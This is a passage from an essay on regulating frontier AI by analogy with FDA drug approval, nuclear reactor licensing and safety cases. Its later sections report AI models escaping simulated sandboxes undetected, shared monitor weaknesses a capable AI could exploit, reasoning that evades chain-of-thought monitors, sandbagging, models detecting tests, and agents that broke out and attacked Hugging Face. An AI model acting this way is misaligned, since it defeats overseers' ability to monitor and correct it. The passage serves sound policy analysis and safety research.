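In a drug trial, a useless drug can pass by luck, or a useful one can fail. Researchers usually design trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that this limit should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. They estimate the harm from data on the burden of each disease in the United States, then look for the limit that minimizes expected harm. They are applying the reasoning behind the threshold formula to trial design.

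An earlier version of the work, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), puts the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, about 11 times the usual one. Most patients die soon after diagnosis and have no good alternative treatment, so withholding a useful drug does far more harm than giving them a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit is about 1.2%, so the usual one is too lenient.

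The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on both the limit and how many of the tested drugs are useless, so a limit of 27.9% doesn't mean that 27.9% of approved drugs would be useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs and half of them don't work. About 13 useless drugs would pass under the usual limit and about 140 under the looser one. More of the drugs that work would pass too, and for a disease like pancreatic cancer that could easily justify approving more useless ones.

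The FDA was making such judgements informally long before anyone calculated them. Smith wrote in 1956 that the agency would let a company sell a drug known to be dangerous if it could save or prolong life and no safer remedy existed. Similarly, an AI regulator could demand less evidence for a model that screens scans for tumours than for one that could attack a power grid. But patients with pancreatic cancer would mostly bear the extra risk of a looser drug standard themselves. If a regulator loosened the standard for a dangerous AI model because it might cure them, everyone else would bear the risk too.

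### Testing a product without a defined use

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a leading history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with AI in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They don't reject approval altogether, and they expect that governments could learn enough from other AI rules and better tests to overcome some of these difficulties.

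The product is hardest to define when a regulator asks what it is for. The FDA approves a drug for the conditions on its label, so a company with a new arthritis drug has to show that it is safe and effective for arthritis. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and help another break into a bank. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, warns that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts and might miss a model's unexpected abilities or its effects on society. The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best and could be unworkable for the general models they are built on. The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) also wants regulation to depend more on what a system does in practice than on its underlying capability.

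Drugs don't have perfectly defined uses either. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes that the FDA never evaluated, and about a fifth of prescriptions are for such purposes. But a doctor still has to decide that the drug suits the patient, whereas most people use chatbots without a professional making that decision.

The objection about uses is also much stronger against testing whether a model works than against testing whether it is dangerous. Toxicologists look for the dose of a drug that kills an animal, and the result is informative whatever disease the drug is for. A regulator could likewise test whether a model can break into well-defended computers without first listing everything people might do with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate for the general model and, in high-risk areas, a second gate for each application, with the burden of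 proof on developers. This division seems right, because the first gate could test for severe dangers and the second could test whether, for example, a diagnostic tool gives correct diagnoses.

Even the second gate would be hard to design. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, before and after they are sold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the agency's proposal to classify a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The FDA was still working this out for medical devices, so a new agency would struggle to do it for every other use of AI.

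### Endpoints and randomised trials

Drug trials depend on agreed *endpoints*, the outcomes that researchers measure, such as how many patients die within five years. Some harms from AI have usable endpoints. Researchers could randomly give some doctors an AI assistant and count how many diagnoses each group gets wrong. They could test a chatbot's effect on users' mental health in the same way.

Regulators can't run a controlled trial of a permanent loss of human control. There is only one world, so there would be no comparison group, and nobody could safely wait for the outcome. A regulator would have to use a warning sign instead, such as how often a model evades its restrictions in tests. Drug regulators also use substitutes. They often approve blood pressure drugs because the drugs lower blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. But they know from many earlier trials that lower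 blood pressure means fewer strokes. Nobody has comparable evidence about which test results predict that an AI would escape control. An AI model might also game the test, which isn't a risk when measuring blood pressure.

Trials are poor at finding rare harms, even when the endpoint is clear. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but tens of millions of people had taken it by then. The FDA can accept some uncertainty about rare side effects because it can act once they appear. An AI regulator could also act after most kinds of harm appeared, but it could not act after extinction.

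Still, the history of drug approval weakens the argument that a government must wait for good tests before requiring evidence. The 1938 Act did not specify which tests companies had to run, and randomised trials were then very rare in medicine. Companies and the FDA developed the testing methods together. In 1956, Smith reported that companies were investigating new drugs more thoroughly than ever before. The AI Now Institute cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies might also discover better ways to test their models if they had to provide evidence before selling them.

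This argument has a limit, because drug regulators in 1938 already had some good tests. Testing sulfanilamide's poisonous solvent on animals would have revealed the danger, and a laboratory identified the poison soon after the first deaths. Later mistakes were also survivable, so regulators could learn from them. An approval rule would probably improve the evidence about ordinary AI harms within a few years, but its effect on evidence about catastrophe is much harder to predict.

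### Harm before approval

A drug in a laboratory is harmless to almost everyone outside it, so the main safety check can come just before sale. For some people in the thalidomide case, that was already too late. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans took the drug in an unregulated trial, and *Certified Safe* counts 17 children born in the United States with defects caused by the drug. The 1962 law therefore also let the FDA require evidence from animal tests before human trials.

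AI needs an earlier check even more than drugs do, because models can harm outsiders during testing, as they did at Hugging Face. *Certified Safe* adds that a foreign government could steal a finished model before the company released it. It proposes a process that begins before training, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need permission to train the model, and would have to describe its security measures and the abilities it expected the model to have. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after it passed these tests.

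This plan would catch some dangers that an ordinary premarket rule would miss, but *Certified Safe* concedes that a company might secretly use a model internally before approval. It also concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them.

If a government thought requiring permission before training was too restrictive, it could borrow the rule for human trials instead. A company would submit its safety evidence before starting a large training run or giving a new model broad access to its own computers, and could proceed after 30 days unless the regulator objected. This would cost less than a full approval process, and would be far stronger than the voluntary review in the 2026 executive order because the regulator could stop the company from proceeding. But the rule would work only if the regulator had enough staff to read the evidence in time.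 Kelsey could restart the review period for thalidomide because she had read Merrell's application closely. An agency with a few overworked experts might let a dangerous training run begin because nobody had reviewed the evidence.

The main argument against either rule is that only large companies could afford to comply. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes this seriously and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. The problem is smaller for frontier models than for drugs or ordinary software, because training one already costs so much that few companies try.

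### Changes after approval

A drug company sells the same molecule for decades, and if it changes even the coating, the FDA may treat the result as a new drug. AI companies routinely retrain their models, give them new tools and rewrite their instructions. If every change needed approval, a company might have to wait months to fix a security flaw, but without any further approvals, the regulator's decision would soon apply to a version nobody was using.

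The FDA already has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also calls for repeatedly checking how well AI performs where it is used, because approval alone can't show that.

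Such a plan would work for routine updates to a frontier model, but not for an update that let the model do something nobody had anticipated. It would also have to cover the instructions and software around the model, which made a large difference in OpenAI's tests. A regulator who approved the model as it runs in ChatGPT would therefore know little about how it behaves when another company connects it to different software.

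## The analogy with nuclear reactor licensing

A reactor accident can harm people who never chose to use nuclear power, so reactors are a closer match than drugs for what proponents fear from AI. Stuart Russell has used the comparison to argue that a company can't excuse itself from a safety rule by saying it doesn't know how to comply. American law has required licences for civilian reactors since the 1950s and is unusually explicit about who has to prove what.

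### What the applicant must show

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a civilian reactor without a licence. The applicant must give the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), enough technical information for it to find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. So if the NRC's own staff order a licensed plant to shut down and its owner contests the order, the staff have to justify it.

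Before a plant can operate, the NRC must make the findings in the federal regulation *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* (eCFR). The company must have substantially finished the plant as its permit describes and be competent to run it, and there must be "reasonable assurance" that it can do so without endangering the public.

*Adequate protection* is the level of safety that the NRC must require regardless of cost. It does not mean zero risk, and the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with the regulations has reached it. *Reasonable assurance* is how confident the NRC must be that a plant reaches that level. The NRC has refused to equate it with 95% confidence or any other percentage, and a federal court held in 1976 that it does not mean proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a hearing, the applicant must prove disputed facts by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard.

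Reactor licensing is strict mostly because of what the applicant has to prove, even though that standard of proof sounds low. The applicant has to describe the site and the design in a safety analysis report and calculate how the plant would respond to a list of severe accidents. For example, if the largest cooling pipe suddenly broke, the emergency cooling would have to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if an important part of the emergency system also failed. Pessimistic assumptions like these help avoid the mistake Talbot Page warned about, in which a court is satisfied that a product is probably safe enough and ignores a large chance that it is very dangerous.

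The applicant also submits an environmental report, an emergency plan, proposed operating limits and a programme for checking the quality of construction. NuScale, for example, which designs small reactors, sent the NRC an application of about 12,000 pages and made some two million more available to the agency's reviewers. The company says it spent over $500 million preparing this material.

### How opponents get a hearing

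Someone who lives near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing, but must first meet a burden of production. Under the hearing rules in the eCFR, an opponent must show a personal stake and raise at least one admissible objection, which the NRC calls a contention. A contention must identify what is wrong or missing in the application and cite facts or expert opinion in support, so a general claim that nuclear power is dangerous would not be admissible.

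Many opponents fail this test. Eric Epstein opposed a 20-year extension for two reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, citing finances, water use and emergency planning. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2007), a licensing board found that he had a sufficient stake but no admissible contention. The NRC renewed the licences in 2009.

If a contention is admissible, the applicant must answer it and loses the point if the board remains undecided. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010) explicitly divides the burden in disputes about storing used fuel. The applicant bears the "risk of non-persuasion", Wigmore's phrase, and whoever wants a full hearing must show that one is needed.

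This resembles the two-stage rule that a participant in the AI pause debate proposed. Under that rule, however, developers would have nothing to prove if critics never produced evidence of danger, whereas the NRC's staff must review the whole reactor application even if nobody objects. Congress decided in 1954 that reactors are dangerous enough to need a licence, so opponents do not have to argue this again for each plant.

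The NRC adopted the stricter test for contentions in 1989. NRC staff later wrote that the Commission wanted to prevent abuses of the hearing process, which had drawn criticism in the years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The test seems fair mainly because opponents can read the applicant's reports. If an AI law required equally specific objections but let companies keep their safety evidence secret, critics would be in much the same position as the critics of leaded petrol were.

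### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown using *probabilistic risk assessment*, because they cannot run enough reactors for long enough to measure it directly. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would turn each one into a disaster, and combine the probabilities. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first full assessment of American reactors, published in 1975.

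A *fault tree* shows how failures combine. If an accident requires several independent failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add them, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. Suppose a power cut damages a reactor's core only if all of the following happen:

- The outside power supply fails, which happens 0.03 times a year.
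- Both backup generators fail, with a probability of 0.0014. They could fail separately (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004) or because of a shared cause, such as a flood (0.001).
- A steam-driven cooling pump stops before the power returns, with a probability of 0.1.

The expected frequency of core damage is 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or about once in 240,000 years. These figures are invented, but they show why shared causes of failure matter. The flood and similar events account for over 70% of the risk. A third generator would make it far less likely that all the generators fail separately, but if the same flood would disable it too, the total risk would fall by only 28%. In 2011 a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

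A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. For a large early release of radioactive material, one that happens before people nearby can get away, it is 1 in 100,000. For new designs the NRC uses a stricter benchmark of 1 in a million for any large release. These benchmarks guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence. Russell's figure of a one-in-a-million annual chance of a meltdown is a hundred times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage.

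The United States has about 95 power reactors. If each only just met the core damage benchmark, the expected number of damaged cores would be 95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 a year, or about one every 105 years. The chance of at least one in 40 years would be about 32%. Large early releases would happen about once every 1,050 years.

American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had two partial meltdowns, at Three Mile Island and at the Fermi plant in Michigan. At the benchmark rate, the expected number would be 0.5, and the chance of two or more would be about 9%. So early reactors were probably more dangerous than the benchmark allows, but two accidents are too few to be sure.

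### Building before safety is proved

The Fermi plant was also the subject of the Supreme Court's main decision on when an applicant has to prove safety. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, asked to build an experimental sodium-cooled reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The government's committee of reactor safety experts reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a construction permit anyway because it expected further research to answer the open questions before the plant was finished.

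Several trade unions sued, arguing that the law required a definite finding of safety before construction, partly because the Commission would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. An appeals court agreed, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by seven votes to two. It held that the Atomic Energy Act provided for two steps, and that the definite finding could wait until the company applied to operate the plant. The company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used.

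The company finished the plant and got permission to run it. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted. Engineers had added the piece late in construction as an extra safety measure. The reactor was at only about 15% of its planned power, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. It restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

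The accident does not show that the Supreme Court was wrong, because the company had by then satisfied the Commission that the plant was safe enough to run. A requirement to prove safety before construction might not have helped either, because nobody foresaw this failure. Regulators also do not always give in to the pressure that worried Douglas. In 1982 the NRC halted work on the almost finished Zimmer plant in Ohio because the owners could not show that it had been properly built. The owners then converted it to burn coal.

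The two-step rule is sensible for reactors because they cannot melt down before anyone loads the fuel. Most of the danger begins at the second step, when the company has to prove its case. But failing at that point is expensive for the company, so since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction.

### The British test

In Britain, a company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation for each nuclear site. It must keep an up-to-date *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. It must also reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable".

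The leading decision on what "reasonably practicable" means, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board said it would cost too much to support all its roads. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that it had not done so. Under a 1974 law, a company charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable must likewise prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

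Suppose an extra cooling system would prevent harm worth £20 million over a plant's life. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would require it only if it cost less than £20 million. If a factor of ten counts as grossly disproportionate, the British company must install it unless it would cost more than £200 million. British regulators also normally treat a member of the public's risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever it would cost to reduce.

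The American rule for existing plants is nearly the reverse. If the NRC wants an improvement that goes beyond adequate protection, it usually has to show that the improvement would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost.

The British test could be useful for AI even while nobody can measure the overall risk, because it is often easy to see that a particular precaution would help. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to prove that it could not reasonably have switched on the monitoring that would have warned it before the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company could take every practicable precaution and still leave a 10% risk of human extinction, so the test also needs an upper limit on risk. Nobody knows how to show that a frontier model's risk is below such a limit.

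### Whether the burden is too heavy

Critics of nuclear regulation say it has made a safe source of energy slow and expensive to build. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Applicants have also had to pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about $300 an hour for its reviewers' time, so a long review costs them fees as well as lost sales.

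Delay can also kill people. By one widely used estimate, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if it replaced coal, each year of delay would cause about 200 deaths. If a year of extra review cut the annual chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would save about 54 lives over 60 years, far fewer than the delay would take. The gap would be smaller if the reactor replaced gas or a coal plant with good filters, but the example shows how a regulator that considers only accidents can cause more deaths than it prevents.

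The burden of proof explains only part of the cost. Vogtle's builders got their licence in 2012, about four years after applying. Most of the later delay came from unfinished designs, faulty parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse. Many American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

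The criticism is also partly about speed, which a government can often improve without changing what applicants have to prove.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have mostly tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, requires the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. If an applicant wants to build an already approved design at or next to an existing plant, the NRC must generally decide within 25 months. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, requires a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on keeping an existing one running. It also directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety.

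A deadline can shift the burden of proof if the applicant wins when the regulator misses it, as drug companies did under the 1938 Act. But in its March 2026 proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, the NRC interprets the order's deadlines as applying to approvals of applications that its review has found to meet the requirements. An applicant who has not shown that a reactor is safe therefore still gets no licence.

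The proposal became a final rule in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings often used to take years, and the NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year. Hearings will start soon after the NRC admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The standards for applicants have not changed.

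Opponents may still find it harder to get a hearing, because a burden of production is harder to meet in less time, even if its wording stays the same. The NRC said in March that it would "refine but not raise" the test for contentions, and the law firm Pillsbury also concluded that the proposal would not materially alter the test. But the NRC (2026) proposed to give opponents 45 days instead of 60 to file contentions against many applications, including licence renewals. It also proposed that applicants answer contentions with evidence at the outset, so opponents would need their own evidence ready early. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* supports faster hearings but objects to moving burdens earlier in this way. The institute favours nuclear power, so its objection carries more weight.

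Another October rule now lets applicants rely on tests of demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still show that they comply with the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate that a design is safe. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that was in the eCFR by July 2026, also keeps the requirement of reasonable assurance.

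In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of its independent safety committee, which had doubted the Fermi reactor in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues. Fermi's design was very novel, so the committee would presumably still have examined it.

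Much of the rewriting is unfinished. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July, and *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance) counts eight proposals in July and August alone. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to drop outdated requirements for both existing and new plants and rely more on estimates of risk. The rules finalised in October leave the burden of persuasion on applicants. The bigger danger is that staff with 18 months to decide will accept weaker evidence than they would with more time.

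### Licensing AI like a reactor

Probabilistic risk assessment is the most attractive part of the analogy to people who want a numerical limit on AI risk. No one can directly test whether an AI system meets Russell's suggested limit for extinction, perhaps 1 in 100 million a year. But nuclear engineers estimate the probability of very rare accidents by combining failure rates they can measure, such as those of pumps, valves and generators. AI companies might try to do the same with the safeguards around a model.

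Suppose three monitoring programs each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000. A capable AI that wanted to avoid notice would search for shared weaknesses, unlike a flood or a worn-out valve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared information, so a flaw that one found could help hundreds of others. Multiplying failure rates, as reactor safety analyses do, could therefore make an unsafe AI system look safe.

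Engineers also understand reactors much better than anyone understands AI. They know the physics well enough to calculate how hot the fuel will get after a pipe breaks, and they broadly agree on which failures to study. They have still missed some failures. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged about 1,600 cables, disabling much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. AI developers can't calculate what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and they have no agreed list of ways it could go wrong. An AI law could borrow the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", but the phrase is useful in nuclear law because detailed regulations, written over decades, spell out what it requires.

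The lack of an operating record is a weaker objection. When the first American power reactors opened in the late 1950s, they had almost no record, and Rasmussen's assessment was nearly two decades away. Regulators could license them before anyone had a good estimate of the risk because they relied on wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and distance from cities to limit the damage if something went wrong.

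Those protections depend on a reactor staying where it is. The worst nuclear accidents contaminated large areas, but people could leave, and a reactor can't copy itself to another country. A frontier model is also in known data centres while a company trains it, so a government could license the site and require strong security. That protection disappears if someone steals the model or it gets out on its own, as OpenAI's agents did.

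The Supreme Court's two-step rule fits AI poorly for a related reason. Unlike a half-built reactor without fuel, which can't melt down, a half-trained model may already be capable of harm, and developers usually have to run it to find out. AI companies would therefore need something more like a fuelling licence than a construction permit, and would have to provide evidence before a large training run and again before each major increase in what the model can do or access.

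Nuclear law has a precedent for proceeding in stages. The regulation on operating licences lets a company apply to test a reactor at no more than 1% of full power while a hearing continues. An AI regulator could similarly let a company test a new model with no internet access and only a few users. But a reactor at 1% power produces far less heat, while these restrictions would not make a model less capable. The model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. By the time a company has spent billions of dollars on training, its regulator will face the pressure that Justice Douglas described.

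## What it would take to show that an AI system is safe

A nuclear regulator may be under pressure, but it at least has a detailed safety report to read. AI developers have no settled format for such a report. In 2024, two groups of researchers suggested that developers borrow the safety case, which British nuclear companies already have to write (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, *Safety Cases*; Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

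### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The *objective* defines what counts as safe enough, for example a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. The *argument* is a set of claims that, if all true, mean the system meets the objective. The *evidence* supports each claim. The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

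In a safety case, a developer has to explain why the tests it ran and the rules it followed are sufficient, because listing them doesn't meet the burden of proof. Engineers in energy and transport once relied mainly on design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies think hard enough about what could go wrong. A developer with a responsible scaling policy also has to explain why a model that stays below the policy's thresholds is safe to release.

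Some engineers think safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and to check. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. This seems wise, because the people who write the safety case usually want the system approved.

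Akash Wasil and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for regulators in *Affirmative safety* (2024). Regulators would list the kinds of catastrophe that worry them and set a limit on the probability of each, and developers would have to show that their risks were below those limits. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for biological weapons made with AI's help, and 1 in 1,000 for an extreme concentration of power. These examples don't specify a time period, but a real rule would need to, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century.

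### A small case from top to bottom

Suppose a company wants to offer a fairly weak chatbot to anyone with a free account. For a system like this, Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective: the chance that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year. The company argues that its model is too weak to cause such an event. A much simplified case might look like this:

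| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** for one year of public use, the risk is below 1 in 10 million | Claims 1 to 4 |
| **1.** The model could cause such an event only by helping someone make a pathogen or by attacking vital computer systems **(weakest step)** | Experts searched for other ways and found none |
| **2.** Either route would require abilities that the company can test, such as breaking into a practice network | Experts' analysis of the steps in each kind of attack |
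| **3.** The model fails these tests, even after extra training meant to help it pass | Test results, which outsiders have checked |
| **4.** It will still be too weak in a year, even if users connect it to better software | Forecasts of such improvements, and a promise to write a new case after substantial retraining |

The company can measure or monitor most of claims 2 to 4, but it can't show that its list of dangers is complete. Clymer and colleagues warn that the experts are unlikely to think of every strategy. They say the company must therefore argue that its experts are about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems that might use them.

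A small doubt about claim 1 is enough to make the case fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the experts missed a route to disaster, and that someone would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it that year. The risk from this gap alone is 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Running the tests in claim 3 more often would not reduce this risk.

The company doesn't need millions of tests to support Claim 3. Someone who has failed ten times to lift 50 kilograms will not lift 200. Similarly, if a model fails at the first stage of a simple attack in a few hundred attempts, that is good evidence that it couldn't complete a much harder one. The main exception is *sandbagging*, where a model fails on purpose. Training the model on demonstrations of the task is meant to bring out any ability it has been hiding.

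### When a model is no longer too weak

Clymer and colleagues call the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe an *inability* argument, and they expect developers to need other arguments as models improve. In a *control* argument, the developer says that safeguards would stop the model from causing a catastrophe. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer says that the model could cause one but won't. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that have earned at least as much trust as human experts.

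In 2026, OpenAI's safety case for its Astra model shifted within a few weeks from inability (the model lacks dangerous abilities) to control (restrictions prevent their misuse). In August, OpenAI accepted the burden of persuasion by slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September, it had concluded that Astra did have such abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it still planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful abilities to trusted testers.

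A control argument holds only if the safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

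Monitors can also read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but models are increasingly able to work without writing it down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

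A developer who defers to an AI adviser on whether a system is safe must first show that the adviser is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

### How many tests it would take

For a trustworthiness argument, the obvious evidence is a long record of good behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it behaves well in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If we set this equal to 5% and solve for p, we get the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, at 95% confidence:

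p ≈ 3 / n

To show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. At $100 a trial, three million trials would cost $300 million.

Showing that a model meets a limit on catastrophes would require far more trials. If a model has a billion conversations a year, and each is equally likely to cause a disaster, the chance per conversation must be below 1 in 10^16 to meet an annual limit of 1 in 10 million. The developer would need about 30 quadrillion trials to show this.

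Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The most critical flight systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, there is only about a 50% chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. Testers would need to see 99 years without a failure to be 99% sure of one more. Other evidence, such as careful design, can add some confidence, but they thought it could not make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

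Regulators certified aircraft with such software anyway, partly because engineers could show how they had written and checked the code, which AI developers can't do for a model's behaviour.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. AI companies often run a model many times on the same scenario. If three million runs use only 1,000 scenarios, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model misbehaves, the company has only about 1,000 independent trials and can bound the failure rate at 0.3% rather than one in a million.

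The other assumption is that the trials represent real use. They often don't, because the public will put far more effort into tricking a popular model than any test team can. Some inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically are also too rare to turn up in testing. Clymer and colleagues call these *black swans*. If one input in 10 million has this effect, three million random tests have a 74% chance of including none. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive about ten such inputs.

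Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much the choice of trials affects a measured failure rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. All four occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic's original search, which covered only hacking tests, had found about one incident in every 47,000 transcripts. The original search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which is why a developer that reports no failures in n trials has to show that it would have noticed one.

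### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test. Then only the other 4% of runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Three million good runs would count as 120,000, and the developer could show only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 40,000. This estimate is too pessimistic if the model often wonders about a test and then acts as it would have anyway, and too optimistic if the model fails to suspect a test only in easy cases.

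Researchers could throw out the runs in which the model mentions a test, but the model may suspect one without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The tools suggested that in about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected a test but didn't write that it did.

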